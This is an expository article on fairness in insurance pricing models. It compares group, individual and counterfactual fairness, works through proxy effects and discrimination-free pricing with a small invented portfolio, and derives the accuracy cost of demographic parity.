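# Fairness and accuracy in pricing models: the conflicts between group, individual and counterfactual fairness

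## How prices are modelled and what each kind of fairness requires

Insurers and lenders use statistical models to set a price for each customer. For example, a motor insurer predicts what a driver will cost in claims, and a lender predicts whether a borrower will repay. Most jurisdictions forbid firms to base prices directly on certain characteristics, such as race and, in some places, sex. But these characteristics correlate with others that firms are allowed to use, such as occupation or place of residence, and a good predictive model will pick up the correlation. Computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of fairness for such models, mostly for yes-or-no decisions like hiring, and actuaries (the statisticians who price insurance) have more recently adapted them to prices.

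Definitions of fairness fall into three families. Group fairness compares totals or averages across groups, and requires, for example, that men and women pay the same on average. Individual fairness requires that two similar drivers pay similar prices. Counterfactual fairness requires that a woman pay the same price she would have paid had she been a man. What each definition requires of an insurer depends on how the insurer sets its prices.

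### From claims data to a price

A motor insurer sells a policy before anyone knows what that policy will cost. What it has is a record of past policies, showing for each one the characteristics of the driver and the car, the time on cover (the exposure), the number of claims and their amounts. Henckaerts, Côté and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods*, set out the usual route from there. The insurer fits one model for claim frequency, the number of claims per year on cover, and another for claim severity, the average cost of a claim. It then multiplies the two predictions:

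pure premium = expected frequency × expected severity

A driver expected to make 0.05 claims a year, at €2,000 a claim, has a pure premium of €100. The price charged also includes expenses, profit and commercial adjustments, which much of the research on fairness leaves out.

Insurers model claim frequency and severity separately because the data for each are so different. Most policies produce no claim. In the French portfolio of about 678,000 policies used in *Is TabPFN the Silver Bullet for Insurance Pricing?* (Deprez, Verbeke and Verdonck, 2026), only 24,944 had a claim. Data on claim amounts are therefore scarce, and they are also skewed, with many small claims and a few enormous ones. Multiplying the two predictions assumes, for convenience, that frequency and severity are independent, but *Joint Distributional Copula Regression for Insurance Claim Frequency and Severity via Boosting*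 (2026) notes that the same risk factors may drive both.

The standard tool for each half is the generalised linear model, or GLM. The actuary typically sorts drivers into categories (age band, region, type of car) and the fitting procedure finds a coefficient for each category. For frequency the model has the form

ln(expected claims) = ln(exposure) + β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_q z_q

where each z equals 1 if the driver belongs to the category and 0 if not. Coefficients that add up on the logarithmic scale multiply on the scale of prices, so a coefficient of 0.2 for young drivers raises their expected frequency by about 22%, whatever else is true of them. An insurer can print the result as a table of multipliers. That transparency is a large part of why GLMs still dominate.

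A boosted-tree model combines many small decision trees instead of using such a table. Each tree sorts policyholders with yes-or-no questions (is the driver under 25? is the car worth more than €30,000?) and predicts one value for everyone in the same final group, or leaf. One small tree predicts badly, so boosting starts from a crude prediction, fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds a scaled-down version of that tree's output, and repeats this hundreds of times. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) introduced what is now the best-known implementation, which also penalises trees with many leaves or extreme leaf values to keep the model from fitting noise. The procedure finds which combinations of factors matter without anyone specifying them in advance. This helps it predict claims, but it also means that several harmless-looking factors can combine into a fairly good guess at a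 driver's sex or ethnicity.

The evidence is mixed on whether GLMs or boosted trees predict better. Henckaerts and colleagues found that boosted trees outperformed GLMs on a Belgian motor portfolio of 163,212 policyholders. Deprez and colleagues, using Belgian data from the same year and the French portfolio, found that the GLM predicted claim frequency better than XGBoost in both countries, but that XGBoost predicted claim severity better in France. They used fixed settings for XGBoost instead of tuning it to each dataset, which may explain some of the disagreement.

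### What happens when the insurer leaves the attribute out

A protected attribute, written D, is a characteristic that should not drive the price under law or policy. A rating factor, written X, is any other characteristic the model may use, such as mileage, car value or postcode. Y is the claim cost. A rating factor is a proxy when it carries information about D, so that a model can use it in D's place. Huang and Xin, in *Designing Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, describe two drivers of the same age, with comparable cars and long safe records, who live across the street from each other but in different ZIP codes, and one pays hundreds of dollars more. ZIP codes can stand in for race even when the insurer never records race. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, prefer the term "proxy effects" to "proxies" because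 one variable can both help predict claim costs and stand in for D. A postcode, for example, may carry real information about traffic and theft and also about who lives there.

Two prices serve as reference points in this literature, and Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *What is Fair?*, define both. The best-estimate price is the expected claim cost given everything, the protected attribute included:

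μ(x,d) = E[Y | X = x, D = d]

The unawareness price is the expected claim cost given the rating factors alone:

μ(x) = E[Y | X = x]

Accuracy here means closeness of the price to expected claims. The common yardstick is the average squared gap between price and actual claims, and for any price computed from X and D that gap splits into two parts:

E[(Y − price)²] = E[(Y − μ(X,D))²] + E[(μ(X,D) − price)²]

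The first part of the squared error is luck, meaning who happens to crash this year, and no choice of price can reduce it. The second part, the excess squared error, is zero only for the best-estimate price. In motor insurance, luck makes up so much of the total error that a pricing change can move a lot of money between drivers while barely changing the headline accuracy figure.

Insurers want accuracy because premiums that fall short of claims threaten their solvency, and because competitors with better models can offer good drivers lower prices. Inaccurate pricing also leads to adverse selection, in which overcharged drivers leave and undercharged ones stay. According to Fei Huang in UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, a drop of less than 1% in prediction accuracy can cost an insurer 3% to over 4% of its profit.

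Leaving D out of the model looks like the obvious way to stop it from affecting the price, and it is common practice. The trouble is visible in a standard identity of probability theory:

μ(x) = Σ_d μ(x,d) · P(d|x)

The unawareness price for a driver with rating factors x is the average of the best-estimate prices for each group, weighted by the probability of belonging to that group given x. These probabilities enter through the data without anyone specifying them, because the average claims of drivers with factors x depend on the proportion of men and women among them.

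An example from Lindholm and colleagues shows the size of the effect. (Pregnancy drives part of the cost, so the example is closer to health cover than to motor, but the same arithmetic applies to both.) Half the customers are women, and age is the only rating factor. The women average 35 years old and the men 45, with a standard deviation of ten years in each group. Expected cost equals age, plus 20 for women between 20 and 40, minus 10 for men of any age. At age 25, the best-estimate price is 45 for a woman and 15 for a man. About 82% of the 25-year-olds in this portfolio are women, so the unawareness price is 0.82 × 45 + 0.18 × 15, or about 40. The insurer therefore charges 25-year-olds nearly the full female price without asking anyone's sex, and the few men of that age pay more than twice their expected cost. At 60, only about 12% of customers are women, and everyone pays about 51, close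 to the male price of 50.

Proxy inference requires two conditions. The rating factors x must help predict the attribute d, so that P(d|x) differs from P(d), and the best-estimate price μ(x,d) must still depend on d once x is known. Suppose an insurer records braking, speed and night driving so thoroughly that sex adds nothing to the prediction of claims. Then μ(x,d) is the same for men and women with the same record, so no proxy inference takes place, however well the record predicts the driver's sex.

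Real portfolios seldom satisfy that condition. Côté and colleagues studied about 768,000 vehicles in Québec, treating a low credit score as the protected attribute. They compared the unawareness price with a discrimination-free price, which averages the best-estimate price over the attribute using the same weights for every customer. Simply omitting the credit score would give most policyholders a modest rebate but could overcharge a minority by 15% to 30%, differences that would mostly disappear in a portfolio-wide average.

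### Equal treatment of groups

*Demographic parity* requires prices to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. For two groups a and b and every amount m,

P(price ≤ m | D = a) = P(price ≤ m | D = b)

For motor insurance, this means the share of women who pay more than any given amount, such as €600, equals the share of men who do.

*Mean parity* is weaker and requires only equal averages:

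E[price | D = a] = E[price | D = b]

Men and women might both pay €400 on average, but the men's prices could range from €150 to €1,200 while the women's are all close to €400. These prices satisfy mean parity but violate demographic parity. Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) gives the formula for equal averages under the heading of demographic parity and wrongly adds that it implies independence. Côté and colleagues call mean parity weak parity and demographic parity strong parity.

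*Conditional demographic parity* applies the same test among drivers who match on a list of permitted factors, written X_p:

P(price ≤ m | X_p = x, D = a) = P(price ≤ m | X_p = x, D = b)

If car model and the local rate of car theft are the permitted factors, men and women who match on both should face the same distribution of prices. Someone has to choose the permitted factors, and that choice largely determines what the criterion requires. *Antidiscrimination Insurance Pricing* (Xin and Huang, 2024) gives local car thefts as an example of a legitimate factor and a driver's speeding tickets as an example of one that is not. The criterion is the same as demographic parity if no factors are permitted, and it requires only leaving out the protected attribute if every rating factor is permitted.

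A further criterion brings in what actually happened on the road. *Equal average price given actual claims*, which machine-learning researchers know as equality of opportunity, requires

E[price | Y = y, D = a] = E[price | Y = y, D = b]

Among drivers who made no claim last year, for instance, men and women should have paid the same on average. This criterion has clear appeal in criminal justice or hiring, where the outcome may reflect something stable about the person. It has less appeal in insurance because, as Xin and Huang caution, a year's claims depend heavily on chance and may not reveal a driver's true type. Boonen and colleagues explain the criterion as a comparison of people with the same expected claim cost, but the formula conditions on actual cost, which can differ greatly from expected cost for any one driver. In the Québec data, about 97% of observations had no claim, so the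 comparison at y = 0 includes almost everyone and the criterion ends up close to mean parity.

*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) includes a *sufficiency* criterion, under which claims must be independent of the protected attribute among customers who pay the same price. If a group of men and a group of women all pay €400, the two groups should claim the same amount on average. An insurer would recognise this as a check that its prices are right for both groups.

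### Equal treatment of individuals

None of the group criteria protects any particular driver. An insurer whose male customers pay more on average could reach mean parity by handing large discounts to men chosen at random, and the men who missed out would have good reason to complain. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made this kind of objection to group parity and proposed a condition on pairs of people instead. They wrote it for systems that assign each person a probability distribution over outcomes: the distributions for two people may differ by no more than the distance between the people themselves. For prices the condition becomes

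|price(x) − price(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

where d measures how dissimilar two customers are and L is a constant that fixes how much price difference a unit of dissimilarity can justify. If two drivers match in everything except that one covers 12,000 kilometres a year and the other 12,500, their prices may differ by a few euros and not by a hundred.

What the condition requires depends on d, the measure of how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues wanted this measure to be specific to the task and open to public criticism, and they expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it rather than the firm doing the classifying. They also admitted that justifying a measure is among the hardest parts of their proposal. In insurance, the natural candidate is expected claim cost, as Boonen and colleagues suggest. But if the insurer computes expected cost with sex as an input, a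 man and a woman with identical cars and mileage may count as dissimilar, and the condition permits different prices for them. If d compares only rating factors such as car and mileage, the same two people count as identical and must pay the same. The similarity condition therefore cannot settle whether sex should affect prices, because the answer depends on the choice of d.

Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, use an extreme form of the second option. They treat two customers as identical if all their rating factors match and as incomparable otherwise. Among identical customers, the lowest price must be at least a fraction α of the highest. With α = 0.8, if a woman pays €400, a man with the same rating factors pays at most €500. With α = 1, they pay the same.

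*Fairness through unawareness*, the simplest rule, requires the price to be a function of the rating factors only, price = f(X), so two drivers with the same car, mileage and postcode pay the same whatever their sex. The literature usually classes it as individual fairness because it guarantees equal prices to people with equal rating factors. It does not prevent discrimination through proxies, as the example of the 25-year-olds above shows.

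### The same driver with a different attribute

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, start from the observation that a protected attribute may influence the rating factors themselves. Their criterion needs a causal model, meaning a set of assumptions about which characteristics influence which, together with background traits U that nobody observes. A price is counterfactually fair if, for a customer with factors x in group a,

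P(price_{D←a}(U) = y | X = x, D = a) = P(price_{D←b}(U) = y | X = x, D = a)

for every price y. The subscript D←b means that the attribute takes the value b in place of a, and that whatever the attribute influences changes along with it, while the background traits stay as they were. (How much should change along with it is itself open to dispute.) In motor terms, a woman's price would be the same had she been a man with the same temperament behind the wheel.

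A car insurance example from Kusner and colleagues shows how far counterfactual fairness is from unawareness. Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars, while members of one racial group prefer red cars for reasons unrelated to aggression and are no more accident-prone than other drivers. An insurer that prices on car colour alone will overcharge that group, even though it doesn't use race. If the insurer adds race to the model, the model can separate the part of a driver's preference for red associated with race from the part associated with aggression, and charge only for the latter. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear model this is equivalent to pricing on aggression itself, and is therefore counterfactually fair.

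The counterfactually fair price breaks the unawareness rule, because two owners of red cars pay different prices if their race differs. A regulator who forbids any use of race would therefore forbid this price and allow the counterfactually unfair one. An insurer could satisfy both rules by pricing only on characteristics that the protected attribute does not influence, but many portfolios have few such characteristics.

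### Paying for one's own risk, or sharing it

People disagree about these criteria partly because they disagree about what insurance is for. Under *actuarial fairness*, each customer pays the expected cost of their own risk. Under *solidarity*, customers share costs across groups, and some knowingly pay more than they are likely to cost so that others can afford cover. Côté and colleagues describe solidarity as levelling premiums and actuarial fairness as levelling profits. Someone who favours actuarial fairness will regard the best-estimate price as the fair one, and will accept that young men pay more than young women if they crash more. Someone who favours solidarity will want demographic parity instead.

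Xin and Huang link each view to the interests of those who hold it. Insurers favour prices that follow risk, which they describe as treating similar people similarly, while high-risk customers and their advocates favour parity between groups. Both ideals fail at the extreme. If an insurer could foresee every accident, it would charge each driver for his own future claims, and drivers would no longer share risk. A single flat price for all drivers would give careful ones a reason to leave. Research that Zhang and colleagues cite suggests that the public is willing to accept some subsidy as long as prices broadly follow risk.

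The unawareness price, E[Y | X], can be classed under either solidarity or actuarial fairness. Zhang and colleagues call it the solidarity price, because men and women with the same rating factors pool their costs. Côté and colleagues class it with actuarial fairness, because it is the most accurate price available without D and does nothing to bring the two groups' averages together. Both descriptions are right, since men and women with the same rating factors can pay the same price while the group averages differ widely, if men and women tend to have different rating factors. Côté and colleagues also treat causality as a separate dimension of fairness, on which a price difference is acceptable if the factor behind it affects claims and is not just a proxy for the protected attribute. Counterfactual fairness addresses a related concern but is stricter, since it can rule out even a real cause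 of accidents if the protected attribute influences it.

A flat price satisfies group, individual and counterfactual fairness together. If every driver pays €190, all groups pay the same, similar drivers pay the same, and nobody's price would change if their sex or race were different. But a flat price doesn't distinguish safe drivers from dangerous ones. Can a price that does distinguish between them satisfy all three kinds of fairness, and how much accuracy must the insurer give up to achieve this?

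## A small worked example: what removing proxies does to prices

"Removing a proxy" can mean deleting the rating factor from the model, correcting the weight the model gives it, or subtracting the part of it that the protected attribute predicts. These methods lead to very different prices, even in a portfolio with a single rating factor.

This section uses an invented portfolio with round numbers so that readers can check the arithmetic. It has 1,000 drivers, 500 in group a and 500 in group b. The rating factor X is annual mileage, either low (X = 0) or high (X = 1). In group a 20% of drivers have high mileage, and in group b 80% do. Each driver's expected claims are €100, plus €100 for high mileage and €50 for belonging to group b, perhaps because group b drives on more dangerous roads, a factor the insurer does not record. These effects add to keep the arithmetic simple, although in a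 typical GLM they would multiply.

| | Low mileage (X = 0) | High mileage (X = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Group a | 400 drivers, €100 each | 100 drivers, €200 each |
| Group b | 100 drivers, €150 each | 400 drivers, €250 each |

Under the best-estimate price, each driver pays the amount in the table. Drivers in group a pay €120 on average, and those in group b pay €230. Of the €110 gap, €60 comes from mileage, because the share of high-mileage drivers is 60 percentage points higher in group b, and €50 comes from group membership.

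If the insurer leaves the group out, it charges the average cost of everyone with the same mileage. Four in five low-mileage drivers belong to group a, and four in five high-mileage drivers belong to group b, so the unawareness price is

at X = 0: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 150 = 110

at X = 1: 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 250 = 240

High-mileage drivers now pay €130 more than low-mileage drivers, although high mileage adds only €100 to anyone's expected claims. The extra €30 is the proxy effect. High-mileage drivers are 60 percentage points more likely to belong to group b, which adds €50 to expected claims. The 100 high-mileage drivers in group a are overcharged the most, paying €240 for expected claims of €200. The 100 low-mileage drivers in group b pay only €110 for expected claims of €150.

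### Correcting the coefficient

The discrimination-free price keeps mileage in the model but stops it from standing in for the group. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, define it as

h*(x) = Σ_d μ(x,d) · P*(d)

The insurer first fits the best-estimate model, with the protected attribute included. For each customer, it then works out what that model would charge at every value of the attribute, and averages those prices with the weights P*(d). Unlike the weights behind the unawareness price, these do not change with x. (The economists Pope and Sydnor had proposed essentially the same procedure in 2011, as Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge.)

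If each group has a weight of one half, low-mileage drivers pay 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 150 = €125 and high-mileage drivers pay €225, so high mileage again adds €100.

The insurer has some freedom in choosing the weights. A weight of w on group b gives prices of 100 + 50w and 200 + 50w, so the price difference for mileage is €100 for any w. But total income depends on w, because the average price is 150 + 50w. This matches average claims of €175 only if w = 0.5, the actual share of group b. Lindholm and colleagues show that using the actual shares always balances income and claims if the effects of the rating factors and the attribute are additive.

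When the effects of a protected trait and other rating factors aren't additive, discrimination-free prices may collect too much or too little. Lindholm and colleagues illustrate this with an invented health portfolio in which women claim more often than men and make up 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers. An insurer that ignores sex would estimate 0.229 claims a year for smokers and 0.176 for non-smokers. The discrimination-free estimates are 0.200 and 0.184, so about 70% of the apparent effect of smoking was an effect of sex. Because smoking raises claims more among women than among men, the discrimination-free estimates total only 110.77 claims, while the portfolio had 112. They close the gap by raising the weight on women from 44.8%, their actual share of the portfolio, to 48.3%.

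Correcting the coefficient makes prices somewhat less accurate. In the worked portfolio, every driver's discrimination-free price is €25 away from their expected claims, so the excess squared error is 25² = 625. Under the unawareness price, 800 drivers are €10 off and 200 are €40 off, which gives an average of 400. No price that uses mileage alone can have a lower average squared error than the unawareness price, but its largest errors fall on the drivers whose mileage is unusual for their group.

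The correction can also depend on thin data. Half of the €225 price for high mileage rests on the claims of group a, which supplies only a fifth of the high-mileage drivers. Sometimes a group has no customers in a category. Lindholm and colleagues imagine an insurer that records education, with "girls college degree" as one of the categories. No man holds such a degree, so the insurer has no best-estimate price for men in that category to average with the price for women. It could put all the weight on women, but if the data also include a boys' college, no set of weights will work. The insurer must then drop the education factor or assume that men and women differ by the same percentage whatever college they attended, an assumption it has no data to check.

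### Deleting the factor

Whether deleting a proxy is a good idea depends on how much it affects claims directly, apart from its link to the protected attribute. Lindholm and colleagues contrast native language, which in some places is closely tied to race but has little direct effect on claims, with diabetes, which may be more common in some ethnic groups but also raises health costs directly.

Suppose mileage, like native language, had no effect of its own. Expected claims would be €100 in group a and €150 in group b, and the unawareness price would be €110 at low mileage and €140 at high mileage. If the insurer deleted mileage, everyone would pay €125. The discrimination-free formula would give the same price, so the insurer would lose nothing by deleting mileage.

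In the worked portfolio, though, mileage is like diabetes. Deleting it leaves the insurer with no rating factor, and everyone pays €175. The excess squared error is 4,625, more than seven times that of the discrimination-free price. (A real insurer would still have other factors, and some of them would take over part of the role of mileage, including its link to the group.)

The flat price does at least charge both groups the same on average. Could a less drastic price based on mileage do that too? Write p₀ for the price at low mileage and p₁ for the price at high mileage. The average in group b minus the average in group a is

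(0.2p₀ + 0.8p₁) − (0.8p₀ + 0.2p₁) = 0.6(p₁ − p₀)

This is zero only if p₁ = p₀, so in this portfolio any price that uses only mileage and has equal group averages must be flat. The same formula gives the gap for the other mileage-based prices: 0.6 × 130 = €78 for the unawareness price and 0.6 × 100 = €60 for the discrimination-free price.

Lindholm and colleagues use a similar case in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* to argue against demographic parity. Expected claims equal a rating factor X₁, which has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute. Once X₁ is known, the attribute doesn't help predict claims. They conclude that demographic parity would leave this insurer only the flat price, while a competitor whose customers happened to show no such correlation could still use X₁. Treating the two insurers differently does seem arbitrary. But the claim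 about the flat price is too strong, because their example has a second factor, X₂, which is independent of X₁ and has a correlation of 0.9 with the attribute.

The combination 9X₁ − X₂ is uncorrelated with the attribute and, because all the variables in the example are jointly normal, also independent of it. A price proportional to that combination would satisfy demographic parity with only about 1% of the flat price's excess squared error. It would be an odd tariff, since customers would get a discount for a high X₂, which has no bearing on their expected claims. If mileage is the only factor, the insurer has no second variable to offset mileage's correlation with the attribute.

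### Residualising the factor

Boonen and colleagues describe a price that can equalise the group averages without being flat, which they call the orthogonal model. For each rating factor, the insurer fits a linear regression of the factor on the protected attribute and keeps only the residual:

X* = X − b₀ − b₁D

With two groups, the regression simply predicts each group's average. X* therefore measures how far a driver's mileage is above or below the average for their own group. In group a the average is 0.2, so X* is −0.2 for low mileage and 0.8 for high. In group b the average is 0.8, so X* is −0.8 for low mileage and 0.2 for high. The insurer then fits its pricing model to X* in place of X. In the worked portfolio a linear fit gives

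price = 175 + 100X*

The slope is 100 because high mileage adds €100 within each group and X* has the same average in both. Group a pays €155 at low mileage and €255 at high mileage, while group b pays €95 and €195. Both groups pay €175 on average.

| Price (€) | a, low mileage | a, high mileage | b, low mileage | b, high mileage | Gap in group averages, b minus a | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
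| Best-estimate | 100 | 200 | 150 | 250 | 110 | 0 |
| Unawareness | 110 | 240 | 110 | 240 | 78 | 400 |
| Discrimination-free | 125 | 225 | 125 | 225 | 60 | 625 |
| Residualised | 155 | 255 | 95 | 195 | 0 | 3,025 |
| Flat | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 0 | 4,625 |

If two drivers, one from each group, both have low mileage, the driver from group a has expected claims €50 lower than the other but pays €60 more. The €60 is the slope of 100 times the difference of 0.6 between the groups' average mileage. Everyone in group a pays €55 more than their expected claims, and everyone in group b pays €55 less. Although the insurer set out to remove the influence of the group, its prices now depend on group and overcharge the one with the lower risk.

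This is a simple case of feature distortion. Subtracting the group average cuts the correlation between mileage and group, but it also changes the meaning of the values. A value of −0.2 now means low mileage in group a, and 0.2 means high mileage in group b. Those two drivers are 0.4 apart on the new scale, while two low-mileage drivers from different groups are 0.6 apart. Under a similarity measure based on X*, drivers with expected claims of €100 and €250 would therefore be closer than two drivers from different groups with the same mileage. Boonen and colleagues tested the residualised price on real claims and attribute its poor individual fairness to this distortion.

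The equal averages also depend on the linear fit. Residuals have no linear correlation with the group, but they can still reveal which group a driver belongs to. Here, each of the four values of X* corresponds to exactly one combination of group and mileage. A boosted-tree model could split the drivers at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and learn average claims of €150, €100, €250 and €200. These are the best-estimate prices, so the full gap of €110 would return. Real rating factors take many more values and the groups overlap, so a tree would rarely identify the group so exactly. Still, an insurer that residualises its factors and then trains a flexible model on them can't assume that the proxy effects have gone.

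### Averaging the claims instead

A further method from Boonen and colleagues leaves the rating factors alone and changes the claims on which the model trains. It borrows from synthetic control, which economists use to estimate the effect of a policy in one place by comparing it with a weighted average of similar places that did not adopt the policy. Here the protected attribute takes the place of the policy. For each driver, the insurer does the following:

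1. It takes all the drivers in the other group as a pool of possible matches.
2. It chooses weights for them so that the weighted average of their rating factors is as close as possible to the driver's own. Factors that predict claims better count for more in judging closeness.
3. It applies the same weights to their claims, which gives an estimate of what this driver would have claimed as a member of the other group.
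4. It averages that estimate with the driver's actual claims, half and half.

The insurer then trains a new model on the original rating factors and the averaged claims, and uses its predictions as prices.

In the worked portfolio, every driver has exact matches in the other group. A low-mileage driver in group a has expected claims of €100, and the matching drivers in group b have expected claims of €150, so the average is €125. The average is the same for a low-mileage driver in group b, and it is €225 for high-mileage drivers in either group. A model trained on these averages predicts €125 for low mileage and €225 for high mileage, which are the discrimination-free prices.

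The two prices agree because the groups are equal in size. Suppose group b made up only 20% of the portfolio and everything else about the groups stayed the same. The discrimination-free price, weighted by the actual shares, would fall to €110 and €210, and the insurer would still collect an average of €142 per driver, equal to average claims. The synthetic-control price would stay at €125 and €225 because it always weights the two groups equally, so the insurer would collect an average of €15 too much per driver.

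Synthetic control normally requires weights that are non-negative and sum to one, but Boonen and colleagues do not state this requirement in their formula. Without it, the insurer could "match" a driver with X = 0 by giving everyone in the other group zero weight, which would also make the estimated claims zero.

A more basic difficulty, which Boonen and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody can test the match in the usual way. An economist studying a new policy can check whether the weighted average tracked the real place before the policy began, but there is no comparable period before a driver's sex took effect. The insurer therefore has to assume that drivers who match on the recorded factors would have had the same claims but for their sex.

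Both the synthetic-control price and the discrimination-free price hold mileage fixed while switching the group. Neither adjusts for any extra driving caused by belonging to group b, so both leave the €60 gap between the group averages.

### Who needs to know the customer's group

Once the model is built, an insurer can quote the discrimination-free or the synthetic-control price from mileage alone. To quote the residualised price, it has to find out which group each new customer belongs to, because a low-mileage driver may owe €155 or €95. No refinement can get around this, since a price based on mileage alone has equal group averages only if it is flat. Suppose the insurer didn't know the group and subtracted the overall average mileage, 0.5, from everyone's X instead. Its formula would become 175 + 100(x − 0.5), which gives €125 and €225. That is the discrimination-free price again, with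 its €60 gap. (The barycentre price, which aligns the whole price distributions of the groups, also requires the customer's group at the point of sale.)

This is a legal problem as well as a practical one. Lindholm and colleagues count a price as free of direct discrimination only if the insurer can compute it from the permitted rating factors. Residualised mileage depends on the group as well as on mileage, so a price based on it discriminates directly, even though the new variable is uncorrelated with the group. They have since extended this objection to transformed inputs in general, except where the transformed variable means something in its own right. For instance, the same waist-to-hip ratio can indicate different health risks in men and women, so a health insurer might have good reason to adjust it for sex. It is hard to think of a similar reason for adjusting a driver's mileage for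 the average of their ethnic group.

Boonen and colleagues take a more permissive view. They say the residualised and synthetic-control prices satisfy regulators because they use the attribute only to prepare the data, and the finished models predict without it. The finished synthetic-control model does predict without the attribute, but the residualised model does not, since their formula for X* contains the attribute, D. They also cite no regulation that allows an insurer to use the attribute to build a model if it doesn't use the attribute to quote prices.

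A regulator could reasonably draw the line there, and some recent research assumes that it will. In *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, Miao and Pesenti (2026) let the insurer use every characteristic when modelling losses, which they say gives a better understanding of the risk. They then adjust the probabilities used for pricing as little as possible so that small changes in the protected attribute have no effect on the price. But they also keep the expected loss for each set of rating factors at its original value, to avoid cross-subsidies. In the worked portfolio, a pure premium would therefore stay at the unawareness price of €110 or €240, and the method could change only prices that include a margin for risk. So allowing insurers to use the attribute in modelling does not determine how much of the proxy effect they will remove.

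An insurer with permission to use a protected attribute still needs data on it. According to Boonen and colleagues, many insurers in the EU do not collect their customers' gender, because EU law forbids them to price on it. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2025) proposes that a trusted third party hold the attribute instead. The insurer sends the third party its claims and rating factors, and can transform the rating factors first. The third party fits a separate model for each group, averages their predictions with fixed weights, and returns the discrimination-free prices. The insurer never learns who belongs to which group, and doesn't need to know when it quotes a price to a new customer.

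The third party's records may contain errors, some of them deliberate. One way to protect privacy is to record the wrong group for a known proportion of people, chosen at random, so that no single record is reliable. Unless the third party corrects for these errors, they bring back the proxy effect. If the records were wrong for one driver in ten in the worked portfolio, the supposedly discrimination-free prices would be about €118 and €232, roughly halfway back to the unawareness prices. If half the records were wrong, the prices would equal the unawareness prices. Zhang and colleagues develop estimators that correct for the errors, whether or not the third party knows the error rate.

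An insurer may know the attribute for only some of its customers, for example because the others declined to answer. The simplest response is to train the best-estimate model on only the complete records, but this wastes data. *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network that takes only the rating factors as input and produces a separate price for each value of the attribute. The network also learns to predict the attribute where it is missing, so it can be trained on incomplete records too. On simulated data, it was about as accurate as a conventional network when the attribute was known for everyone, and clearly more accurate when the attribute was missing for many customers.

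## Proofs of conflict between equal group prices, equal treatment and accuracy

In the worked portfolio, the residualised price and the flat price were the two with equal group averages, and they also had by far the largest errors. Part of this error arises because the portfolio has only one rating factor, but the rest would arise in any portfolio in which the groups' expected claims differ. Statisticians have worked out the smallest loss of accuracy that equal group prices require under various rules about what the insurer may use.

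### The cost of leaving the attribute out

For any price f(X) that uses the rating factors alone, the excess squared error splits in two:

E[(μ(X,D) − f(X))²] = E[Var(μ(X,D) | X)] + E[(μ(X) − f(X))²]

The variance term measures how much expected claims differ between groups among people with the same rating factors. It is the cost of ignoring the attribute, and no choice of f can reduce it. The other term is the cost of departing from the unawareness price μ(X). With two groups, the variance at x is

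P(a|x) · P(b|x) · [μ(x,b) − μ(x,a)]²

In the worked portfolio, this gives the unawareness price an excess squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 × 50² = 400 at either mileage. The excess error disappears if the group makes no difference to claims once x is known. It also disappears if x completely reveals the group, because the insurer can then infer the group from x.

### Equal averages from the rating factors alone

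Now suppose both groups must pay the same on average. Write p_a(x) and p_b(x) for the proportions of groups a and b that have rating factors x, and p(x) for the proportion of the whole portfolio. The insurer wants the price closest to μ(x) that satisfies

Σ_x f(x) · [p_b(x) − p_a(x)] = 0

Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for minimising under a constraint, give

f(x) = μ(x) − λ · r(x), with r(x) = [p_b(x) − p_a(x)] / p(x)

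Putting this into the constraint gives λ = gap / Σ_x [p_a(x) − p_b(x)]²/p(x), where the gap is the average unawareness price in group b minus the average in group a. The squared error added to that of the unawareness price is then

gap² / Σ_x [p_a(x) − p_b(x)]²/p(x)

In the worked portfolio, the gap is €78 and the sum is 0.6²/0.5 + 0.6²/0.5 = 1.44, so the added error is 78²/1.44 = 4,225. Including the 400 for ignoring the group, the total error is 4,625, the same as for the flat price. The correction raises the low-mileage price by €65 and lowers the high-mileage price by €65, which makes both €175.

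By Bayes' rule, the correction r(x) equals P(b|x)/P(b) − P(a|x)/P(a), so it depends on how strongly a customer's rating factors suggest membership of group b. An insurer that is not allowed to ask about the group therefore has to guess it to equalise the averages. For a given gap, equalising the averages reduces accuracy less when the guess is better, because the sum in the denominator grows as the factors predict the group more accurately.

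With more rating factors the price need not be flat. Suppose the insurer also records which of two phone networks each driver uses. The network has no effect on claims and, within each group, no link to mileage, but 20% of group a and 80% of group b use network 2. The formula now gives these prices:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low mileage | €175 | €125 |
| High mileage | €225 | €175 |

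Both groups pay €175 on average and have the same price distribution, with 16% of each group paying €125, 68% paying €175 and 16% paying €225. The excess squared error falls from 4,625 to 3,825. But the insurer achieves this by giving a €50 discount for using a phone network that has nothing to do with driving.

*Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) proved that such effects are general. For two groups and under mild conditions, the most accurate price with full demographic parity depends on the customer only through μ(x) and a quantity proportional to r(x). The paper also proved that no parity price can keep the order of the unawareness prices within each group, unless those prices already satisfied parity or the rating factors reveal some people's group. In the example, the flat price removes this order and the phone-network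 price reverses part of it. Among low-mileage drivers in group a, those on network 1 have the lower unawareness price (€103 against €125) but pay €50 more under the phone-network price.

### Full demographic parity when the insurer knows the group

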